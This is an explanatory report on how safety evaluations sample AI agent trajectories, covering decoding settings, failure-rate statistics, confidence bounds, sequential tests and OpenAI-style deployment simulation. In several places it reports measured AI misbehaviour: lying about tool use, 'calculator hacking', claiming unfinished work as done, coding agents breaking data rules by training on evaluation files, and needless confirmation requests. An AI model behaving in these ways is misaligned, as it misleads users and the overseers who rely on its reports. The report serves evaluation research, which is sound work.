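# How safety checks on autonomous agents sample possible trajectories

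## What a trajectory is and what a safety check estimates

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account, and runs in a loop. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next action. Before releasing an agent, developers usually give it tasks in a test environment and look for dangerous results, such as a deleted database, a leaked password or money sent to the wrong account. An agent normally picks its actions partly at random, so a second attempt at the same task may go quite differently from the first. A safety check therefore covers only some of what the agent could do, and its value depends on how the testers chose what to examine. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars faced a similar problem earlier, and several methods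 now used on agents come from their work.

### Trajectories and rollouts

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's outputs and actions, and the environment's responses, in one attempt at a task. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as files, websites, databases and other programs. Its responses are part of the trajectory because the model reads them, and they change what it writes next. A rollout is one run of the agent, which produces one trajectory.

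Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how far rollouts of the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each, from coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Two rollouts of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs of the same model wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). They diverged at the 94th, and one run went on to search a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its patch in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other fixed the bug.

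Final scores can also differ widely between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Both studies measured competence, not safety, but the way runs diverge isn't specific to competence. An early difference in wording leads to a different tool call, which returns different information, and the two runs never converge again.

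### How a decoding strategy sets the odds

At each position in its output, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding strategy is the rule for choosing a token based on these probabilities. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Other strategies draw a token at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities.

Temperature is the most common adjustment. The software divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A T below 1 makes the most likely tokens more probable, and a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adjusting the temperature leaves every token, however improbable, with some positive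 probability.

Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p decoding, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rules remove all other tokens and rescale the probabilities of those they keep. When one token has nearly all the probability, top-p may keep only that token, but top-k still keeps k tokens, including some very improbable ones, which rescaling makes slightly more probable than before. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) searched for harmful answers under both rules and found them more often under top-k.

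So a safety figure applies only to a model with the decoding settings used in the test. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that evaluators commonly use greedy decoding or sample only a few rollouts, while deployed agents almost always use random decoding. Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, defaults to a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6.

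The effect of temperature varies. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports results for one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, at a range of temperatures. The model's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at every temperature up to 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. Between 0 and 1.0, temperature mattered more for one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, which solved 20.4% of its tasks at 0 and 31.4% at 1.0.

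Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) does not make an agent repeatable in practice, though in theory it should. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The two runs that diverged at the 94th token were both at temperature 0.

### The judge and the failure probability

A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, labels each trajectory safe or unsafe. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes programs as fast and repeatable but brittle, models as able to handle open-ended behaviour but inconsistent between runs, and people as the most trusted but most expensive. The guide also distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A safety judge must likewise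 choose between reading what the agent wrote and inspecting what it changed.

The failure probability, written μ, is the chance that a trajectory drawn from the agent as deployed is unsafe. If J(τ) is 1 when the judge labels trajectory τ unsafe and 0 otherwise, and P(τ) is the trajectory's probability, then

μ = the sum of P(τ) × J(τ) over all possible trajectories τ.

That equals the average value of J over infinitely many rollouts. The definition treats the judge's verdicts as correct, which is a weakness when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one safe trajectory in a thousand. A million rollouts would produce about a thousand false alarms and one true failure.

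### Why every long trajectory is improbable

A trajectory's probability is a product with one factor for each thing that could have gone otherwise. Write aₜ for the agent's action at step t, rₜ for the environment's response, and hₜ for everything that came before the action. Then

P(τ) = p(a₁ | h₁) · e(r₁ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂) · e(r₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

where p is the agent's probability of choosing that action and e is the environment's probability of answering that way. Lin and colleagues treat the environment as deterministic once the agent has made its tool call. Every e is then 1, and only the model's own tokens count. Each p is itself a product over the tokens that make up the action.

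No factor exceeds 1, so a trajectory can never be more probable than its own beginning, and its probability falls exponentially with length. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a trajectory with a probability of about 0.00004. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the trajectory's probability is around 10⁻⁴⁶. Routine work can easily be that improbable because there are so many ways to word it. A low probability therefore does not mark a trajectory as strange, and a likelihood budget (a cutoff below which a check ignores trajectories as too improbable) has to allow for length. μ can also be substantial even when every unsafe trajectory is very improbable, because μ is the sum of the probabilities of a great many such trajectories.

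### A 20-step example

A hypothetical agent that takes 20 steps illustrates these quantities. At each step, it takes its usual action with probability 0.95 and each of 500 alternatives with probability 0.0001. One alternative, deleting the customer database, is destructive, and the other 499 are harmless. The probabilities are the same at every step, regardless of what happened before.

The chance of avoiding the destructive action at one step is 0.9999, so the chance of at least one destructive step in 20 is

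μ = 1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.0020,

or about one rollout in 500. The most probable trajectory takes the usual action every time. Its probability is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and it is safe. A greedy run produces exactly this trajectory, however often the tester repeats it.

The most probable unsafe trajectories contain one destructive step and 19 usual ones. There are 20 of these, one for each position of the destructive step, and each has probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000038. Their combined probability is about 0.00075, well under half of μ. The rest of μ comes from trajectories that combine the destructive step with one or more harmless departures, which are individually less probable but far more numerous. The agent has about 10⁵⁴ possible trajectories.

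The example also shows how strongly μ can depend on decoding. Suppose that each action is a single token and that the stated odds are those at temperature 1 without truncation. Changing only the decoding strategy gives:

| Decoding strategy | Chance of the destructive action at one step | μ over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.000000011 | 0.00000022 |
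| Temperature 2 | 0.0017 | 0.033 |
| Top-p at 0.9, temperature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

Top-p at 0.9 makes this agent perfectly safe, since the probability of the usual action alone exceeds the threshold. It protects real agents less because an action usually spans many tokens, and a destructive command can begin with ordinary words.

### Unusual situations and unusual choices

The product above has two kinds of factor, and a failure can be rare because of either. The agent may handle a rare situation badly, or it may choose an action in an ordinary situation that it hardly ever chooses.

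Suppose an agent tidies up old files. In one task in 10,000, the only backup sits in a folder labelled "temp", and the agent deletes it half the time. Its failure probability across all tasks is therefore 0.00005. A second agent handles such folders correctly but has a 0.00005 chance of deleting the wrong directory on any task. In use, the two agents would fail equally often. A tester who ran both a million times on one ordinary task would expect 50 failures from the second agent and none from the first. A tester who thought of the mislabelled folder would need only a few runs to see the first agent fail.

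Research on vehicles and aircraft has mostly dealt with unusual situations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the system under test is fixed, so failures come from disturbances in its surroundings, each with a known likelihood. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) accordingly writes a trajectory's probability as a product over the environment's disturbances alone. In this report's notation, every p is 1 and every e varies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse for language models, holding the prompt fixed and estimating how often the model's own random choices lead to the event.

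A deployed agent is exposed to both sources. Its overall failure probability is the average of μ over the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks and situations it meets in real use, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The two sources also interact, because an odd early choice can put the agent in a situation that no tester wrote down.

### Does it exist, how often, and can it be ruled out?

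People who ask whether an agent is safe may want any of three different things.

Testers may want to know whether the agent can fail in a given way at all. One unsafe trajectory is enough to show that it can, and searching for one is called falsification. The search can use any method, because a failure counts however it was found. But finding one doesn't show how often failures happen, and a search that finds none proves little unless it was exhaustive. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) argues that for tasks like city driving, it is trivial to show that failures exist, and that what matters is how often they happen and which kinds are more likely.

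Estimation means finding a value for μ. The obvious method is direct sampling, in which testers run the agent as deployed and count failures. They can also use methods that make failures more common, then correct for this by giving each trajectory an importance weight. Either way, the estimate has some error and holds only for the decoding strategy, tasks and judge that the testers used.

The most demanding goal for a safety check is to establish an upper limit on the probability of failure. Formal verification in the strict sense would show that failures cannot happen at all, but it needs a mathematical model of the whole system, and nobody has one for a large language model working on the open internet. Weaker limits are possible. Direct sampling can give a confidence bound, which is a limit that holds with, say, 95% confidence. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes limits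 that hold with certainty on the probability that a model's response to a prompt breaks a rule. These limits cover only single responses, without tools or an environment, and the rule must be one that a fixed program or model can check.

"Above some level" has two readings that are easy to confuse. One is that μ, the total probability of all failures, is no higher than some limit. The other is only that no single unsafe trajectory is more probable than some cutoff. In the 20-step example, a tester could truthfully report that no unsafe trajectory has a probability above 0.00004, yet the agent would still delete the database in one rollout out of 500, which is 50 times that probability.

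### Why one in a million is not negligible

The expected number of failures is the number of runs multiplied by μ. An agent that runs a million times a day with a failure probability of one in a million will fail once a day on average. If the runs are independent, any given day has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and a week without any would be very unusual. At a million runs a day, the 20-step agent would delete about 2,000 databases daily. Yang and colleagues write that with more than a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times.

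Whether the runs are independent affects when failures happen but not their average number. If the failures all come from one unusual situation, such as a faulty update to a popular program, months may pass without a failure before hundreds happen in an afternoon.

Direct sampling needs about 1/μ rollouts for each failure it finds, so safer agents take more rollouts to test. For the 20-step agent, that is about 500 rollouts, which most developers could run. Finding a one-in-a-million failure takes about a million, as many as the agent's users would run on the first day.

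## Running the agent many times

Direct sampling is the simplest way to estimate μ, but it requires a very large number of runs when failures are rare, which is why most of the alternatives exist.

### The estimate and its error

If testers run the agent N times and the judge labels k of the trajectories unsafe, the estimate is

μ̂ = k / N.

The rollouts have to be independent, so testers must reset the environment after each one, and nobody may change the model partway through. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is then

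√(μ(1 − μ) / N).

For rare failures, the error relative to μ matters more. Being off by 0.001 is harmless if μ is 0.2 and useless if μ is 0.0001. Dividing the standard error by μ, and treating 1 − μ as 1, gives

relative error ≈ 1 / √(Nμ).

Nμ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the testers see, and only indirectly on the number of rollouts. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/μ rollouts. The 20-step agent deletes a database in about one rollout in 500, so testers would need about 50,000 rollouts. If μ were one in a billion, they would need 10¹¹. At one cent and one minute each, these would cost $1 billion and take about 190,000 years of running time.

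Direct sampling has strengths, though. Every rollout has probability μ of being unsafe, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that the results of many repeated tests would average out to μ. It needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, so an outside auditor who can only pay to use the agent can still do it. Its accuracy also doesn't depend on the number of possible trajectories. The 20-step agent has about 10⁵⁴ of them, and 50,000 rollouts cover almost none, yet they still give μ to within about 10%. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

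The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many tests is right, but when Nμ is small, no single test gives an estimate close to μ. With 20 rollouts of the 20-step agent, the estimate is 0 in 96% of tests. In nearly all the others it is 0.05, which is 25 times too high.

### What a clean record proves

When a test finds no failures, putting μ̂ = 0 into the standard-error formula gives an error of zero, which is absurd. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this. For 95% confidence, its upper limit is the value of μ at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. In symbols,

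lower = B(0.025; k, N − k + 1) and upper = B(0.975; k + 1, N − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower limit is 0 when k is 0. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) counts this among the methods whose intervals contain the true value at least as often as they promise, whatever that value is. Ten failures in 10,000 runs, for example, give an interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

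The same work describes Okamoto's bound, a simpler formula that fixes N in advance. With N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the estimate is within ε of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the bound holds for every μ, it requires far more runs than necessary when μ is small. To get within 0.0002 of the 20-step agent's μ at 95% confidence, it requires 46 million runs, although about 190,000 would be enough.

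For a clean record there is a shortcut. The chance of no failures in N runs is (1 − μ)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three: if N runs produce no failures, μ is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. (The rule puts the whole 5% on one side. The two-sided interval above has an upper limit of about 3.7/N.)

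For the 20-step agent, whose true μ is 0.0020, the numbers are:

| Rollouts | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | 95% upper limit on μ if none occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 96% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 3% |
| 500 | 1 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

A tester who runs this agent 20 times should therefore expect every rollout to be clean, and that result rules out very little. Even with 1,500 rollouts, a tester would miss the failure one time in 20.

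Requiring a clean record can also reject agents that meet the safety requirement. Suppose a developer must show that μ is below 0.002 by completing 1,500 runs without a failure. An agent with a true μ of 0.001 meets the requirement but passes the test only 22% of the time. To pass about three times in four, it would need a μ of 0.0002, a tenth of the limit.

These limits also apply to single attempts, but an agent in use may try the same thing many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely an agent is to succeed over many attempts if it never succeeded in testing. They reanalyse a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini 1.0 models tried a dangerous four-stage task. Testers started each model ten times from each stage, and every attempt failed. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these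 results show with 97.5% confidence that 185 attempts at individual stages have at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than in the test, which the test results can't confirm.

### Deciding when to stop

Fixing N in advance can waste runs. If an agent fails three times in the first 50 rollouts, another 1,450 aren't needed to show that its failure rate exceeds a limit of 0.002. Testers can instead decide after each run whether to continue, using the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. This test has long been used in statistical model checking, a field that verifies systems by sampling their behaviour.

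As *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) sets it out, the tester chooses two values, an acceptable μ of p₀ and an unacceptable μ of p₁, along with two error rates. α is the chance of rejecting an agent whose μ is p₀, and β is the chance of accepting one whose μ is p₁. The tester then keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each unsafe trajectory adds ln(p₁/p₀);
- each safe trajectory adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), a small negative number;
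- the tester rejects the agent if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and accepts it if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

Suppose p₀ is 0.0002, p₁ is 0.002 and both error rates are 5%. The boundaries are at +2.94 and −2.94. Each failure adds 2.30 to the running total, and each safe run subtracts 0.0018. An agent with no failures passes after 1,634 runs, and each failure postpones a pass by about 1,280 runs. If two failures occur in the first 920 or so runs, the test rejects the agent. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 3,150 runs.

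*AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, cites a classical theorem that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when μ equals p₀ or p₁. But the test reduces the number of runs only by a constant factor. If p₀ and p₁ are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, an agent that never fails still needs 3.3 billion runs to pass.

A tester can't get the same benefit by recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after each batch and stopping when the result looks good. Suppose a team tests the 20-step agent in batches of 1,500 runs, and whenever a batch contains a failure, dismisses it as bad luck and starts another. Each batch has a 5% chance of containing no failures, so after 14 batches the team is more likely than not to have a failure-free one to report. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov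 Decision Processes*, found a version of this mistake in most earlier work on their type of model, where it invalidated the published proofs of correctness. They instead use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every sample. All of the intervals contain the true value with the stated confidence, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds that some tests of this kind remain valid when the runs are not independent, as may happen when several agents share a model.

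### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Few people have sampled a language model enough times to see its rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did so in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. One asks for help writing an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. They used no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training). They put each request to five models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A model trained as a judge then scored every answer for harm.

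| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' safety ranking depended on the number of samples. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples each, it gave harmful answers to more. A tester who compared only a few answers per request would have picked the less safe model for heavy use.

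The judge's mistakes could inflate the right-hand column. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would still show at least one "harmful" answer. The Olmo result suggests that such errors are unlikely to be the main explanation. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had a flagged answer, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's text can't be much above one in 50,000, if its errors are spread evenly. The judge would have to be far less accurate on Llama's text for false alarms to account for 74%.

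All five are small models, and they were answering single questions without tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier agents. For those agents too, though, a safe greedy answer should be compatible with a wide range of failure probabilities. Sampling 10,000 times for every request takes too much compute for routine use, so the same paper proposes an estimator that needs less, which samples from deliberately unsafe copies of the model.

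Much smaller samples are enough to find out what a model usually does. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew answers that the judge put in more than one category (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, or more at high temperatures. But if a model complies with a request once in 100 attempts, ten samples will miss this behavior 90% of the time.

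### How often agent tests repeat a task

Agent tests rarely come near these numbers, mostly because long runs with tools are expensive. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that report scores without confidence intervals. Bjarnason and colleagues write that most researchers run an agent once per task. When they repeated the whole benchmark ten times, scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. They calculate that it typically takes about nine runs of the benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

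Evaluators who repeat runs often do three. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested whether three runs are enough by having coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file, including the seven runs that scored highest. The violation rate was 3.2%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1.5% to 6%. At that rate, three runs would show no violation 91% of the time.

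Some recent safety benchmarks do repeat their tasks. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran four current agents five times each on 110 harmless office requests that could easily go wrong, such as booking a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing it on a shared calendar. All five attempts were safe on 72.7% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 37.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 23.6% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If one safe attempt in five is enough to pass, DeepSeek V4-Pro scores higher than Gemini, at 51.8% to 46.4%. The benchmark kept only tasks that an earlier OpenAI model usually failed, so these are not failure rates for ordinary office work. Five safe attempts also don't show that an agent is reliably safe on a task, since they are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45%.

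Running each test more times reveals more failures. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations where a simulated user or a planted instruction pushed them towards a forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest of them, failed in 3% of the set-ups when each was run once, and at least once in 11% when each was run ten times. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 51%. If every set-up had the same failure probability, ten runs would have produced at least one failure in 26% of set-ups for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for GPT-4o. The much lower observed figures suggest that the models fail often in a minority of set-ups and rarely or never in many others.

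An overall score can hide differences between runs on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times, and its average quality score hardly changed (67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9). Yet half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran part of its safety benchmark three times with one agent and found the overall rate of successful attacks fairly stable. The number of successes differed by at most one in 27 of 30 risk categories. The two results are compatible because changes on individual tasks largely cancel out in an average.

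*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) scores consistency separately for each task. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)², which is 1 if it always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across 15 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. The paper excludes safety violations from the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

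The best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts among tasks depends on what the testers want to learn. If they want to know how an agent handles one critical operation, such as restoring a backup, they have to repeat that operation many times. It is better to run many different tasks once each when estimating the agent's average failure probability across all the tasks it will be given, because repeating a task gives no information about the tasks left out.

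## Drawing test situations from real use

To estimate how often an agent will fail across all its work, testers need a set of tasks in which each kind comes up about as often as it does in real use. Nobody can write such a set from imagination, but a company with a popular product has a record of what people asked its previous model to do and can give the next model the same requests.

### Representative samples and hard cases

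When testers pick past tasks at random, each situation appears in the test about as often as it does in use, so the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the agent's overall failure probability. Most safety test sets instead consist of hard cases that people chose because they expected problems. Situations appear in these sets at different rates than in use, so the failure rate may be very different from the rate in use.

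The file-tidying agent described earlier deletes the only backup half the time when the backup is in a folder labelled "temp". A test set made of such folders gives a failure rate of 50%, against 0.005% in use. The set can also rank two versions of the agent wrongly. If a new version deletes the backup only 10% of the time in these folders but has a new 0.01% chance of deleting the wrong directory on any task, it looks five times safer on the test set but fails about twice as often in use.

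OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations from real traffic, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent those in average traffic. Choosing prompts this way also favours new models, because a new model that fails just as often overall, but on different prompts, will appear to have improved.

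Results on hard cases can also disagree with live measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on that model, reports that 90.1% of the model's messages in adversarial conversations about self-harm were safe, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Experiments with live traffic showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

Hard cases are still the more efficient way to examine a danger someone has already thought of, but random samples can contain situations nobody anticipated. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

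### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way of doing this on OpenAI's own traffic. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. The part kept is called the prefix.
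2. Give each prefix to the candidate, the model awaiting release, and have it write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of responses that the judge flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model, and report how far off the forecasts were.

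The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts and conversations with attached files, so its main results concern chat more than agents. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

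The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the release decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

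Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others under every model. In the data Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88 on a logarithmic scale, and the previous model's rates do almost as well, at about 0.87. In the preregistered comparison, the simulation was closer than an assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

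Some of the 20 categories show where it helped and where it failed:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
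| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast based on last month's rate would have missed. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

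The simulation did better on large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Over the three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), while the hard prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model answered them unsafely and the comparison counted a tie as wrong. Without these three, the hard prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. The ties still reflect a weakness, because the hard prompts showed no change in extremist content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while its rate in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

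Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. This comparison is closer to a developer's position, since nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

The audit in step 3 has had one success, which came when the team ran it on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release after the fact and found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in that model. No other significant new misalignment is known from the ChatGPT traffic in the study. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer ones.

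### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, after release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

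r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the full error. In the first bracket only the prefixes differ, so it measures the shift in what the model is responding to. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so it measures how faithful the simulated environment is. If one bracket is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel and the forecast looks more reliable than it is.

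The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was software that sampled the model's responses differently from the live product, and has since corrected it. But when OpenAI repeated the measurement with GPT-5.5 for its GPT-5.6 system card, the median environment error was still a factor of 1.5, and several categories were off by more than chance would explain. The simulation had also changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so few forecasts have been tested against outcomes.

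The shift in prefixes was smaller, but better engineering will not eliminate it. In a typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions during the period may explain part of this. The team concludes that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations. Even those can't show what people will ask of a new model that can do something its predecessor could not.

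### The smallest rate it can detect

For GPT-5.4, the team also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate above about 0.003%, or one response in 35,000. It based this threshold on the size of the sample taken after release, about 700,000 conversations, and assumed that its audit would detect any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. The team allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour at the threshold would occur 20 times on average in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so the prediction held, provided the audit is as sensitive as the team assumed.

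Before release, the method can detect only more common behaviours, because the study had only about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to replay. By the same reasoning, a new behaviour would have to occur about once in 10,000 responses for researchers to be reasonably sure of finding it. For known behaviours, OpenAI says not to expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of a million conversations.

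### Doing it without private data

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

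*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about its real rate. WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

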